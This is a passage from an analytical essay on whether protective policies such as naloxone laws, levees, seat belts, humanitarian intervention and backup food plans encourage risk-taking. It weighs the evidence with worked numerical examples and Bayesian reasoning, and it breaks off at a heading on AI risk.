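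The choice of years matters because the drug supply was changing. A study covering 1999 to 2014 relies mostly on the few states that passed naloxone laws early, since it can follow the others for only a few years. Most states passed theirs later, as fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading through the illegal market. If a naloxone law cut deaths by 10 per cent, but fentanyl arrived at about the same time and raised them by 27 per cent, deaths would rise by 14 per cent, the same as Doleac and Mukherjee's figure for the Midwest. A researcher who compared the state with places that fentanyl had not reached would wrongly attribute the rise to the law.

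Whether researchers should adjust for fentanyl depends on whether naloxone laws contributed to its spread. Doleac and Mukherjee found suggestive evidence that the laws increased fentanyl use, perhaps because users felt safer taking a stronger drug. If so, adjusting for fentanyl would remove part of the moral hazard they were trying to measure. But if the laws had no such effect, failing to adjust would make a helpful law look harmful. Researchers have to make this judgment before they can choose the right adjustment, and adding more deaths to the data does not settle it.

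Their evidence on emergency visits and theft is also ambiguous. Someone whom naloxone revives may go to hospital, while someone who dies at home does not. Survivors may also go on using drugs and stealing to pay for them. Both figures could therefore rise even if nobody took more risks because of naloxone. The increase would harm hospitals and victims of theft, but it would result from keeping people alive, not from moral hazard.

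Seat belt researchers could also check whether a law had increased belt use, by counting the people wearing belts at junctions. A naloxone law might fail to reduce deaths because drug users took more risks, or because hardly any more of them had naloxone within reach. The offset would be 100 per cent in the first case and perhaps zero in the second. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart without good figures on who carries naloxone.

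The published version of the study, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022), keeps the findings on emergency visits and theft, but reports "no net measurable reduction" in deaths and concludes that naloxone has a clear and important role. Readers who believe that addicted people rarely plan around being rescued will probably still suspect that fentanyl distorted the results, while those who share LePage's view will probably find them convincing.

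### Building behind levees

A levee, a bank that keeps a river off its flood plain, makes the land behind it safer and therefore more attractive to build on. Developers build houses, buyers see no floods, and the local council gains taxpayers. When a flood eventually overtops or breaches the levee, there is more to destroy. Researchers call this the levee effect.

In the United States, insurance rules can strengthen this effect. Owners with federally backed mortgages generally have to buy flood insurance in areas with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. If the government accepts that a levee protects an area to that standard, the requirement no longer applies. Buyers there lose the cover and a yearly bill that would have reminded them of the danger.

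Not all the new building is moral hazard. The land is safer, so it can make sense to build more houses there, just as a driver in a safer car may reasonably go a little faster to save time. The problem arises when other people pay for the losses. *Inviting danger*, a study of US government policy, describes how federal disaster relief, insurance and infrastructure spending shield people from some of the cost of building in dangerous places. It finds the size of the effect very hard to measure, because the money comes from many programmes that also have good aims, such as helping poor families who already live there.

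Flood insurance itself may not make many homeowners careless, because many go without it. Zeckhauser (1996) notes in *The Economics of Catastrophes* that they often fail to buy it even at subsidised prices, or buy it after a disaster and soon let it lapse. But they may be counting on government help after a flood.

According to Fathom, a flood-modelling company, satellite research by Kostas Andreadis found that the urban area on the world's flood plains had almost doubled since 1985, with the fastest growth in the most hazardous parts. Towns have also grown faster behind levees than on unprotected flood plains. These findings don't show how much of the growth levees caused, because cities were also growing outside flood plains and governments tend to build levees where they expect towns to grow.

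Ding, Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the levee effect in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023) by linking urban growth on American flood plains to levee construction. They explain in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, their account of the work, that many things drive urban growth and that levees are too scattered for a national pattern to be obvious. They also found that the levee effect can reverse. If so, the effect depends partly on planning rules and awareness of floods, and a government can build a levee without accepting all the growth that might follow.

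### What rare floods leave unmeasured

Whether a levee does more harm than good depends on how many houses it attracts, how often water gets past it, and how much the water destroys. Even a perfect count of the houses would therefore not be enough to tell. Zeckhauser illustrates this with invented losses for a river on which one flood in three rises above 12 feet, the height at which the levee fails.

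| Flood | No protection | Levee | Restored wetlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 feet | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Above 12 feet | 100 | 150 | 80 |
| Average loss per flood | 47 | 50 | 37 |

The levee prevents all the damage in two floods out of three, but it still leaves the town slightly worse off because a breach is so destructive. Zeckhauser suspects that people would choose it anyway, since they like protection that removes one danger entirely. Wetlands would do more good on average, and they would let small floods through, so people would remember that the river is dangerous.

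The same example shows how much new building would cancel a levee's benefit. If a breach did only as much damage as the same flood would have done without the levee, the loss would be 100 instead of 150, and the average loss per flood would be 33. A 40 per cent increase in the value of property behind the levee would raise that average back to 47, cancelling the benefit. If only one flood in ten overtopped the levee, the property at risk would have to grow by 180 per cent to do the same. So even if levees had caused all of the near doubling of building since 1985, that growth would more than cancel the benefit in the first case but would not be enough in the second.

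To choose between these cases, a researcher needs to know how often the river will exceed the levee. A flood with a 1 per cent chance each year has only a 33 per cent chance of happening at least once in 40 years, so after that time most places would have new housing to count but no flood of that size. Engineers can model one, but they have to assume where the levee would fail and how many residents would leave in time. Those residents may have had little practice at evacuating, because the levee has stopped the smaller floods.

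Past flood losses are poor evidence of a levee effect. Knox (2022) reports that floods cost the United States much more in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, despite billions of dollars spent on defences. A strong levee effect would produce this increase, but a growing and richer country would have had more to lose anyway.

### Whether the seat-belt comparison carries over

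The belt studies refute one general argument against preparing for catastrophes. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people accept a fixed level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. If that were true of everyone, no protection could make anybody safer for long. Deaths inside cars fell after belt laws and stayed lower, so anyone who opposed food plans on these grounds should be less confident.

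It is much harder to conclude that preparing for catastrophes will also save lives on balance. A seat belt cuts the wearer's risk of dying in a crash by 40 to 50 per cent, so the wearer would have to crash 67 to 100 per cent more often to be worse off. In Denkenberger's and Sandberg's models, a rise of 43 or 25 per cent in the probability of war would be enough to cancel the benefit of the food plans. The same change in behaviour could therefore outweigh the benefit of a food plan but not that of a seat belt.

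The number of people making the decisions also differs. Road deaths depend on the choices of millions of drivers, so a few who become reckless barely change the total. The risk of nuclear war depends on a handful of leaders, and perhaps on the least cautious of them. Evidence that people on average do not take more risks when protected is therefore reassuring about highways, but much less so about a crisis in which one unusual leader decides.

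Those leaders also compete with each other, which makes them more like racing drivers than commuters. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Taking a little more risk can win a driver the race, while it saves a commuter only a couple of minutes. Formula One may therefore be the better guide if a government thinks it can gain a lot by outbidding a rival in a crisis. A government may also be alarmed to see its enemy preparing to survive a war, whereas drivers don't feel threatened when someone in another car buckles up.

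The seat belt comparison is unfair to food plans when it comes to who bears the harm. A belt protects the person who chooses how fast to drive, and that person has an obvious reason to relax. Fallout shelters are closer to this case than backup food, which mostly protects people other than those who decide on war. Backup food is more like a soft bonnet that makes a car less deadly to pedestrians. A driver might become slightly less careful after buying such a car, but would still not want to crash.

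Drivers and governments also discover mistakes on the road quickly. A driver who goes too fast is likely to get a fine, a scare or a dented car long before a fatal crash. When four states repealed their belt laws, belt use dropped sharply, and it recovered at once when they brought the laws back within about two years. If belts had caused a surge in pedestrian deaths, officials would have seen it in the annual figures and could have changed the law. People behind a levee, however, may go a century without a warning. A government made overconfident by a food plan might get a warning from a near miss, but it might also get none before the war itself.

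Someone who began with levees instead of seat belts would expect protection to cause danger to build up slowly, unnoticed until it is too late. This pattern is closer to Weiler's fear of a gradually weakening taboo than anything in the seat belt studies. But levees attract houses because people profit from building them, and it is hard to see who would profit in the same way from a food plan. Studies of seat belts and levees cannot show which of these differences would matter most to a leader deciding whether to risk a nuclear war.

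## Humanitarian intervention: whether a promise of rescue encourages revolt

Since the end of the Cold War, many governments have accepted that outsiders should step in when a state massacres its own people. The UN General Assembly endorsed this norm in 2005 as the "responsibility to protect". The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the norm encourages weak groups to rebel in the hope of rescue, and so provokes some of the massacres that its supporters want to prevent. In his theory the norm itself provides the protection, unlike the nuclear taboo, which Weiler fears protection will weaken.

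Kuperman interviewed the leaders who took the risk of revolt, a kind of evidence that researchers on seat belts and geoengineering lack. Many told him they had counted on outside help. It is much harder to establish what they would have done without that hope.

### Insurance that pays out late

In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, Kuperman begins with research suggesting that states that kill civilians on a large scale are usually retaliating. Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr studied 44 episodes of genocide and political mass murder between 1943 and 1988. In at least 30 of them, the victims' group had challenged the state's authority. Most groups do not take that risk. In 1995, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic and communal groups were fighting a serious rebellion.

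Expecting rescue could encourage revolt in two ways, which Kuperman calls irresponsibility and fraud and compares to the effects of insuring a car against theft. A group's leaders may irresponsibly take up arms knowing that they cannot protect their people, just as an insured owner may park somewhere cheap and unsafe. Rebels may also commit a kind of fraud by attacking policemen to provoke a massacre that will bring in foreign forces, just as an owner may arrange the theft. In Kuperman's view, outsiders usually come too late or do too little, so civilians die in rebellions that would not otherwise have started.

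The figures on retaliation support only part of this theory. Harff and Gurr's cases ended in 1988, before the norm emerged, which means many groups had rebelled and suffered for it without any general promise of rescue. Kuperman accepts that rebellions like these happen without such a promise, and that intervention has saved thousands of lives and may have deterred other killings.

Kuperman tested the theory by elimination. Leaders who risk a massacre may not believe the state's threats, may expect a massacre whatever they do, may think they can win alone, may expect rescue, or may not be acting strategically at all. To see which explanation fitted, he interviewed at least a dozen Bosnian Muslim leaders and at least a dozen Kosovo Albanian leaders. He compared their accounts with news reports from the time and interviews with their political opponents.

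### Bosnia: waiting for recognition

Slovenia and Croatia broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991, and Serb and Yugoslav forces overran about a third of Croatia. Bosnia had more Serbs and fewer weapons, so its Muslim leaders had reason to expect worse. At least twice in early 1992 they agreed to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before independence, but each time they backed out within days. They declared independence that March without a division. The war that followed killed about 100,000 people, and the 1995 peace agreement divided Bosnia along lines similar to the plan they had rejected.

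Most of the leaders told Kuperman they had known that the Serbs would attack and that they could not defend themselves. Nearly all said they had believed that international recognition would bring intervention. Omer Behmen, an influential member of the ruling party, said they had to keep fighting "long enough to bring in the international community". The leaders expected the war to kill at least several thousand people, mostly civilians, and thought independence was worth it.

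The timing of the secession supports their account. They did not secede in 1991, when Serb forces were busy in Croatia but foreign governments were not ready to recognise Bosnia. They seceded in March 1992, months before their own forces were ready, because they feared that the offer of recognition might lapse. This timing makes little military sense, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But recognition also brings a seat at the United Nations and access to loans, so a government that expected no rescue might also have waited for it.

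Kuperman concludes that without the prospect of intervention Bosnia's Muslims might not have seceded, or at least not without agreeing on cantons first. Most of the leaders told him that they would still have seceded, but later, with more weapons and foreign support. Both accounts imply some moral hazard, but in very different amounts. The hope of rescue may have caused the war if Kuperman is right, whereas if the leaders are right, it brought the war forward and left Bosnia less prepared.

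### Kosovo: provoking the state

Kosovo's Albanians, who made up at least 80 per cent of its population, lost their autonomy in 1989 and most of their government jobs soon after. For eight years they resisted peacefully under Ibrahim Rugova. In late 1997, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began repeatedly shooting Serbian police. Serb forces killed several hundred civilians in 1998. After NATO started bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, Serb forces killed about 10,000 people and expelled 850,000 Albanians before Belgrade gave in.

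KLA leaders were more explicit than the Bosnians. Hashim Thaci, a KLA founder, said they knew that any attack would bring ruthless retaliation and endanger a great number of civilians. The commander Emrush Xhemajli told Kuperman that the attacks had no military value and that he wanted to make the enemy "become more vicious". These men are easier to believe because they were admitting that they had put their own people in danger, although winners have a reason to present luck as a plan. A press report also described the strategy in 1993, nearly five years before the rebellion, so they did not invent it afterwards.

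The timing in Kosovo supports Kuperman's argument less than the timing in Bosnia does. President George H. W. Bush threatened in December 1992 to intervene if Serbia attacked Kosovo, and Bill Clinton repeated the threat the next year, yet Kosovo's Albanians stayed peaceful. Their militants had no more than a few hundred weapons until 1997, when many more became available from Albania. A full rebellion was under way by early 1998.

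Kuperman replies that the weapons only allowed the KLA to carry out its plan, since it never expected to defeat the Serbs with them. Rugova's colleague Ibrahim Berisha also recalled that Western threats became more serious in 1996 and 1997. The rebels may have needed both weapons and hope of foreign backing. Xhemajli said that without foreign backing, the KLA would have planned for a war of 10 to 15 years while trying to win it. It is unclear whether he would have fought with no hope of that backing.

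The prospect of intervention also seems to have restrained Belgrade for a while. In October 1998 Kuperman estimated that the year's fighting had killed about 700 people and the killing rate was about a hundredth of Bosnia's in 1992. He thought Serb forces were holding back to avoid provoking NATO. Any lives saved by that restraint have to be weighed against the lives lost because the rebels felt bolder.

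Kuperman believes that Serbia could have ended the rebellion with a few hundred deaths if the United States had not forced a ceasefire that autumn, which gave the KLA time to regroup. This is a guess about what would have happened without the ceasefire. It also concerns help that the KLA received, and that help could have prolonged the war even if nobody had expected it.

### What his critics answer

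One published critique objects to the theory's concepts, its choice of cases and its evidence.

According to the critique, writers on the subject use terms such as "norms", "negative precedents" and "provocation" in conflicting ways. The confusion matters in the case of Bosnia. Kuperman himself says that few groups had benefited from humanitarian intervention by 1992, and the Muslim leaders seem to have relied less on a general norm than on what particular governments had done, such as protecting Iraq's Kurds in 1991. American officials also urged the Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegovic, to abandon the canton plan. Another critic argues that such encouragement should not count as moral hazard. If an insurer urges a customer to leave the door unlocked, a burglary that follows is little evidence about the effect of insurance.

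In *Some Caution, Please*, Bílková wants scholars to redefine moral hazard before applying it to intervention, partly by accounting for how likely genocidal violence is. A group that expects a massacre anyway has little to lose by rebelling, whether or not help will come.

Both of Kuperman's main examples are rebellions, so they cannot show how often groups that expected rescue stayed quiet. Suppose that 50 of the 268 groups in 1995 expected rescue, and that 4 of them rebelled, along with 18 of the other 218. Then 8 per cent of each set would have rebelled, so expecting rescue would have made no difference. But an interviewer who spoke only to those 4 groups would find that all of them had expected rescue. Kuperman partly answers this objection by comparing Kosovo's peaceful years with its violent ones, and by asking leaders whether they thought they could win alone.

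The critique also disputes that the norm caused the Balkan wars, and points out that ethnic conflict has declined since 1993 while the norm has grown stronger. The decline makes it hard to believe that the norm caused a large increase in rebellions. The norm could still have had a smaller effect, because the end of the Cold War changed many other things that influence civil wars, and those changes could have masked it.

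A further objection comes from bargaining theory. If the rebels and the state see the same chance of intervention, the state should offer better terms and the rebels should accept them. The threat of intervention would then change the settlement without making war more likely. Weak ethnic groups rebel about as often as strong ones, which fits this argument. Kuperman answers that the two sides may judge the chance differently. American officials hoped that recognising Bosnia would deter the Serbs, but did not intend to promise military protection. The Muslims took recognition as such a promise, and the Serbs attacked anyway. This is a good answer for Bosnia, but it means that the hope of rescue leads to war mainly when somebody misjudges the chance of intervention, or when the state has another reason to fight.

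### Measuring expectations across many wars

Comparing many countries would address the objection about selected cases, but it requires a measure of what people expected before each war. Researchers cannot interview every group that might have rebelled, so they infer those expectations indirectly.

Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, studies outside help for governments instead of rebels. He treats a state as likely to receive such help if it has a hierarchical relationship with another state, as communist governments in Eastern Europe had with the Soviet Union. States in more hierarchical relationships had fewer civil wars, but they were more repressive and faced more dissent of other kinds. This supports Kuperman's assumption that potential rebels think about what outsiders will do. It also suggests a moral hazard among governments, in which they treat their people worse when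 a powerful ally protects them from revolt. But powerful states may choose stable governments as partners, which would produce part of the same pattern. The study also doesn't measure the effect of promising to rescue civilians.

In *Do Major-Power Interventions Encourage the Onset of Civil Conflict?*, Gibilisco and Montero infer expectations from behaviour. In their model, groups decide whether to start a civil war and major powers then decide whether to intervene, each taking the other's choices into account. They fit the model to wars and interventions from the second half of the twentieth century and calculate what each side should have expected. This avoids relying on leaders' memories, but such calculations normally assume that expectations are right on average. Bosnia's leaders expected a much quicker and stronger intervention than they got, so this method could miss the mistake that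 Kuperman thinks led to war. Most of the period also came before the norm of humanitarian intervention, when major powers usually intervened for strategic reasons.

### Models of a better promise

One can accept Kuperman's account of the Balkans and still support intervention. Kydd (2017) accepts it in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities*, but argues that the effect of intervention depends on the kind of help outsiders give.

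In Kydd's model, the government first makes the rebels an offer. If they reject it, war begins and the government chooses a level of atrocities, *α*, between 0 and 1. Atrocities help it to win but also cost it something. In a simplified version, let *m* be the government's military strength, *n* the rebels' strength including any foreign aid, and *k* the cost to the government of each unit of atrocities. The rebels' chance of winning is *n*/(*m* + *α* + *n*), and the government does best by choosing

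*α* = √(*n*/*k*) − *m* − *n*.

The table shows the results if *m* is 0.5 and both *n* and *k* start at 0.1.

| Outside policy | Level of atrocities | Rebels' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 10 per cent |
| Aid that doubles the rebels' strength | 0.71 | 14 per cent |
| Penalties that raise the cost of atrocities by half | 0.22 | 12 per cent |

Aid prompts the government to kill more civilians to protect its lead. Kydd also expects aid to weak rebels to make war more likely. He thinks neither side in a civil war values compromise much, so a slightly better offer will not satisfy rebels who have become stronger.

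Penalties reduce atrocities by 46 per cent in this example. By the break-even formula, they would do net harm only if they raised the probability of war by more than 85 per cent. They do make rebellion somewhat more attractive. But Kydd expects this effect to be small if atrocities make little difference to who wins and the rebels care little about civilian deaths, since fear of atrocities was not restraining such rebels.

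Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, also model the outsider's decision whether to intervene. They find that the prospect of intervention encourages rebellion less when the outsider is relatively neutral and when decision makers face other costs. They conclude that stronger commitments to stop atrocities, if well designed, would reduce the expected level of atrocities. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, however, uses a similar kind of model in which interventions that make war less destructive for everyone also make it more likely.

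These models show that Kuperman's conclusion does not follow from his mechanism alone, but they do not estimate how real rebels would respond. In Kydd's model, atrocities never help the rebels, whereas the KLA thought atrocities would bring in NATO. Kuperman's main proposed reform, in LBJ School's *Why R2P Backfires*, is that outsiders should not help rebels on humanitarian grounds unless the state has targeted civilians. This would give a state that wanted to avoid intervention a reason to spare them, but rebels like the KLA would still have a reason to provoke attacks on civilians.

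### What leaders' testimony can establish

Interviews and archives, unlike surveys of the public, can reveal who made a real decision and which alternatives they considered. Kuperman learned, for example, that Bosnia's Muslim leaders had split three ways over the cantons. Izetbegovic and his vice-president would have accepted them. A second group feared the cantons would lead to ethnic cleansing, and the largest group thought it could win a united Bosnia through war. The last two groups joined to reject the cantons, but only the largest was gambling on rescue.

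However, leaders whose decision had ended in disaster could shift some of the blame to the West by saying later that they had expected protection. Records from the time are more reliable because their writers did not know how events would turn out. In confidential minutes, NATO called the KLA "the main initiator of the violence", which supports the KLA leaders' later accounts. But even a complete archive would show only what leaders expected and intended, and a leader who expected help might have made the same decision without that expectation.

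Later wars leave the same gap in the evidence. In *Darfur*, Kuperman (2009) finds that the hope of intervention made the region's rebellion larger and longer, but he cannot completely rule out other explanations. In Libya in 2011, NATO intervened as government forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, and supporters of the norm saw this as its great success. But Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a summary of Kuperman's research, concludes that NATO made the war about six times as long. The two sides disagree about what the government would have done in Benghazi without the intervention, which nobody can observe.

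Good testimony should still change people's minds. Suppose the Balkan interviews are three times as likely to turn out as they did if the hope of rescue was decisive than if it was not. Someone who had thought this 20 per cent likely should now think it 43 per cent likely, while someone who started at 80 per cent should move to 92. The first person would still think the theory more likely false than true. Evidence from more wars could bring the two closer together, but Kosovo adds less to the evidence from Bosnia than an unrelated war would, because the KLA faced the same enemy and had seen NATO intervene in Bosnia.

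## What the cases show about evidence and prior beliefs

Most researchers now accept that seat-belt laws save lives but still disagree about naloxone laws, even though car crashes and overdoses both kill people every day. Agreement therefore depends not only on having many deaths to count, but also on whether a protection was introduced in different places at different times, whether researchers can observe the people whose behaviour might change, and whether something else was changing too.

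The table compares the cases. Its last column is a rough judgement from published arguments, not a survey of opinion.

| Case | How often the harm occurs | Did the policy vary across places or dates? | Can researchers study the decision-makers? | Can they observe the outcome? | How far opinion converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Daily | Yes, by state and year | Yes, on the road | Yes | Far; the remaining dispute is about the size of the offset |
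| Naloxone | Daily | Yes, but while fentanyl was spreading | Partly | Deaths, but not who carries the drug | Little |
| Levees | Rarely in any one town | Yes, but governments chose the places | Yes, buyers and builders | New houses, but seldom the worst floods | Partly |
| Solar geoengineering | Warming is continuous | Only the information given in experiments | The public, but hardly governments or oil companies | Answers and small purchases | Further on the public than on governments |
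| Carbon removal | Warming is continuous | Plans differ, but the idea spread everywhere | Partly, through pledges and contracts | Emissions, but not the cuts forgone | Little |
| Adaptation | Warming is continuous | It became acceptable almost everywhere at once | The public, and governments partly | Emissions, but not the cuts forgone | Far, mostly for other reasons |
| Humanitarian intervention | About one mass killing a year | Yes, from crisis to crisis | Yes, through interviews | Wars, but not what rebels would otherwise have done | Little |
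| Civil defence | No nuclear war since 1945 | Yes, but often in response to danger | Partly, through archives | No | Little |
| Backup food | No nuclear war since 1945 | Hardly | The public, but hardly leaders | No | Hardly at all |

Seat-belt researchers, unlike naloxone researchers, could check whether a law had changed what people did. Agreement about an intervention does not necessarily mean that evidence settled the question, since people accepted climate adaptation before anyone had tested the fear that it would weaken emission cuts.

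### How far a finding should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a finding should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the question is whether moral hazard is large or small in some case. Then

new odds of a large effect = old odds × (chance of the finding if the effect is large ÷ chance of the finding if it is small).

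The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a finding is 1.2 times as likely under a large effect as under a small one, someone who gave the large effect a 50 per cent probability should raise it to about 55 per cent, and someone who gave it 10 per cent should raise it to about 12. If the finding is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their estimate, however much data there is.

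| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 10 per cent | Starting at 50 per cent | Starting at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 55 | 92 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 96 |
| 20 | 69 | 95 | 99 |

A likelihood ratio of 1.2 leaves the people who started at 10 and 90 per cent almost exactly as far apart as before. About twelve independent findings of that strength would bring the person at 10 per cent up to 50. Twelve surveys of the public are not independent evidence about ministers, because ministers may behave differently from the public, and that would weaken all twelve.

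People can also disagree about the ratio. Suppose deaths rise after a naloxone law, and two researchers reading the same death records both start with a 50 per cent probability that moral hazard is large. One thinks fentanyl would have caused the same rise anyway, so their ratio is 1 and their probability stays at 50 per cent. The other doubts that fentanyl had much to do with it and thinks the rise is four times as likely if moral hazard is large as if it is not, so their probability moves to 80 per cent.

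General beliefs about the world therefore affect both a person's prior and what else that person thinks could have produced the finding. Weiler and Denkenberger's disagreement about why nuclear arsenals shrank in the 1980s is an example of the second effect.

### Evidence that gives only a range

Data sometimes rule out part of the range of possible effects without fixing a single value. Economists call this partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it. He first works out what the data imply with no further assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how far each narrows the range.

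Suppose a researcher asks 100 officials whether a food plan would make them more willing to risk war. Sixty answer, and 12 say yes. If the researcher knows nothing about the other 40, the true share could be anywhere from 12 per cent, if all of them would have said no, to 52 per cent, if all would have said yes. If the researcher assumes that the officials who did not answer are between half and twice as likely to say yes as those who did, the range narrows to 16 to 28 per cent. A reader who rejects the assumption can use the wider range.

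*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point with a die that has a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and choosing a single number in that range would hide how little anyone knows about the die.

A range of estimates can be enough to decide whether a policy does good. The seat-belt data are consistent with an offset of anywhere from zero to perhaps a third, well below the 100 per cent that would cancel the benefit.

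For nuclear war, it is hard to estimate even a range for how much an intervention raises the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of war is 1 per cent, and thirty years pass without one after governments adopt a food plan. The chance of such a long peace is 74 per cent if the plan has no effect on the risk, 69 per cent if it makes war a quarter more likely, and 20 per cent if it makes war 5.3 times as likely. The smaller increase would cancel the benefit of a plan that averts 20 per cent of the harm, and the larger would cancel the benefit of one that averts 81 per cent. Thirty peaceful years would favour no effect over the larger increase by almost 4 to 1, but would barely help distinguish no effect from the smaller one.

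Even the evidence against a fivefold rise depends on the starting figure of 1 per cent. If better relations between the nuclear powers had meanwhile cut the underlying chance to 0.19 per cent a year, a plan that multiplied it by 5.3 would bring it back to 1 per cent, and the record would look the same as if the plan had done nothing.

### The case for saying that nobody knows

In *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*, Weiler argues that nobody can put a probability on what would follow the use of a single nuclear weapon, because there are almost no relevant data and no reliable theory. People preparing for the aftermath can't check their work, either at the time or later, so they get no feedback to learn from.

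Her doubt that anyone has listed all the important consequences is a powerful objection to a rough estimate, because leaving a consequence out of the estimate amounts to giving it a value of zero, which few people would defend.

Large effects may also come without warning from smaller ones. Weiler, replying to a comment about campaigns for nuclear disarmament, suggested that activism may have no visible result until it reaches a certain level. A taboo could weaken in the same way, with each new plan or report seeming harmless until a leader ignores the taboo. If so, several studies that found no effect would be less reassuring than they seemed.

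Her remaining complaint is about false precision. Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a quick assessment of pilot projects for resilient foods, illustrates her worry, though it states its limits unusually clearly. It estimates that cutting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse) by a hundredth of a percentage point would cost about $260 million, with a 70 per cent range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The analyst relied on intuition for two of the main inputs, the chance that pilots would lead to strong food plans and the share of the risk that such plans would remove. Because the model's results varied between runs, the analyst took the median of eleven runs, excluding any negative results. ALLFED's own estimates were about 100 times as favourable.

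A critic could reply to Weiler that preventing nuclear war is just as uncertain as preparing for one. She accepts that prevention is disconcertingly uncertain, but argues that it at least starts from the present world, with which people have some experience, whereas preparation has to work in a world that nobody has seen. This is a fair point about whether food plans would work, but it helps her less on moral hazard, which would happen before the war, among leaders in the present world. By her own reasoning, moral hazard should be somewhat easier to study than the aftermath of a war.

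The philosopher Hilary Greaves generalises the sceptical case in *Cluelessness*. Any act has consequences that nobody can foresee. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom, which children they conceive, and eventually the course of history. Greaves argues that these effects tend to add up to something larger as their number grows, like the steps of a random walk, rather than fading away or cancelling out. But for every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Before acting, a person can reasonably give the two stories equal weight and ignore both.

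In the harder cases, there are real reasons to expect large unforeseen benefits, equally real reasons to expect large unforeseen harms, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is a charity that gives out malaria nets. The number of young children it saves is fairly well known, but saving them also changes the size of the population, for better or worse, and that effect could be larger than the one the charity's evaluators count. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may demand less, which would be a kind of moral hazard.

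Food plans have the same structure, with one argument that they would embolden leaders and another that they would remind leaders of the danger. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments involve different mechanisms, so a person can't simply treat them as equally strong. Greaves rejects any principle that requires a probability of 50 per cent whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

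She explores the idea that a rational person in this position should hold a set of probabilities and stay neutral between them. Suppose someone thinks it equally defensible that a food plan would make war 5, 30 or 100 per cent more likely. If the plan averts 30 per cent of the harm, it breaks even when war becomes 43 per cent more likely. It therefore reduces expected harm at the first two figures and increases it at the third, which leaves that person clueless about the plan. If the plan averts 81 per cent, it reduces expected harm at all three figures and the cluelessness disappears, at least for this effect.

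Greaves allows that this account may be wrong and the orthodox view right, in which case each person should settle on a single probability and act on it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

### Best guesses and forecasters' records

In the discussion of Weiler's essay, Oscar Delaney defended the use of probabilities. Delaney agreed that world politics is hard to predict, but pointed out that so is the success of a start-up, which depends on the founders, rival firms that may not exist yet, new technology and the wider economy. Investors guess anyway, and some make more money than others. Delaney accepted that it might be hard to improve on a first guess about nuclear war, but saw no better way to decide than using probabilities, and expected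 institutions that refused to use them to do systematically worse.

Weiler answered that investors make many bets and get reliable feedback on them, while people who work on nuclear risk do neither. Delaney agreed but cited forecasting competitions, where the most accurate people seem to use probabilities a great deal. Delaney acknowledged that practice might explain their accuracy, since people who love probabilities may spend the most time forecasting. To test this, Delaney proposed taking a few hundred people at random, training half in probability and half in another method of Weiler's choice, and comparing their forecasts about a year later.

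Weiler did not dispute that forecasters do better with probabilities, but she argued that competitions use well-defined questions that resolve soon, so everyone can see who was right. Nobody can write such a question about all the important consequences of a food plan, including the indirect ones, so forecasters cannot practise predicting them or learn from their mistakes. She also thought that good decisions depend on more than good predictions, whereas Delaney considered prediction a large part of them. Another commenter, Noah Scales, suggested forecasting without probabilities, for example by listing the conditions under which an outcome would follow. Weiler found this interesting but thought it did not resolve the disagreement, since it still tested people on questions with a few known answers.

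Her answer is good, but it does not apply to every part of the problem. Some questions can be settled, such as whether a government will fund a food plan by 2030, whether its defence ministry will mention the plan in a strategy paper, and whether officials in a wargame will escalate more often when they have a food plan. Good forecasts on these questions would not be enough to estimate how much more likely such a plan makes war, but they could show that some supposed links between food and war are weak.

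Reasoning from mechanisms means comparing the chance that a mechanism operates with the chance of the catastrophe itself, which may also be small. For a food plan to tip a leader towards war, the leader has to know about the plan, believe in it, and care enough about famine for it to change the decision. Suppose the chances in a given crisis are at most 50 per cent, 50 per cent and 10 per cent, each assuming the one before. The plan could then tip at most 2.5 per cent of crises into nuclear war. If only 1 per cent of crises would otherwise have ended that way, the plan could make nuclear war up to 3.5 times as likely. The calculation also covers only one mechanism. A plan that weakened the nuclear taboo could do harm even if the leader didn't know the plan existed.

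Forecasters' records give some support to both sides. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of short-term prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organisers hoped discussion and prizes would lead the two groups to agree, but the groups still disagreed.

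By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, so their records give little reason to prefer one group's view of the distant future. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. Despite their good general record, the superforecasters underestimated this unusually fast progress by more than the other group did.

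### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

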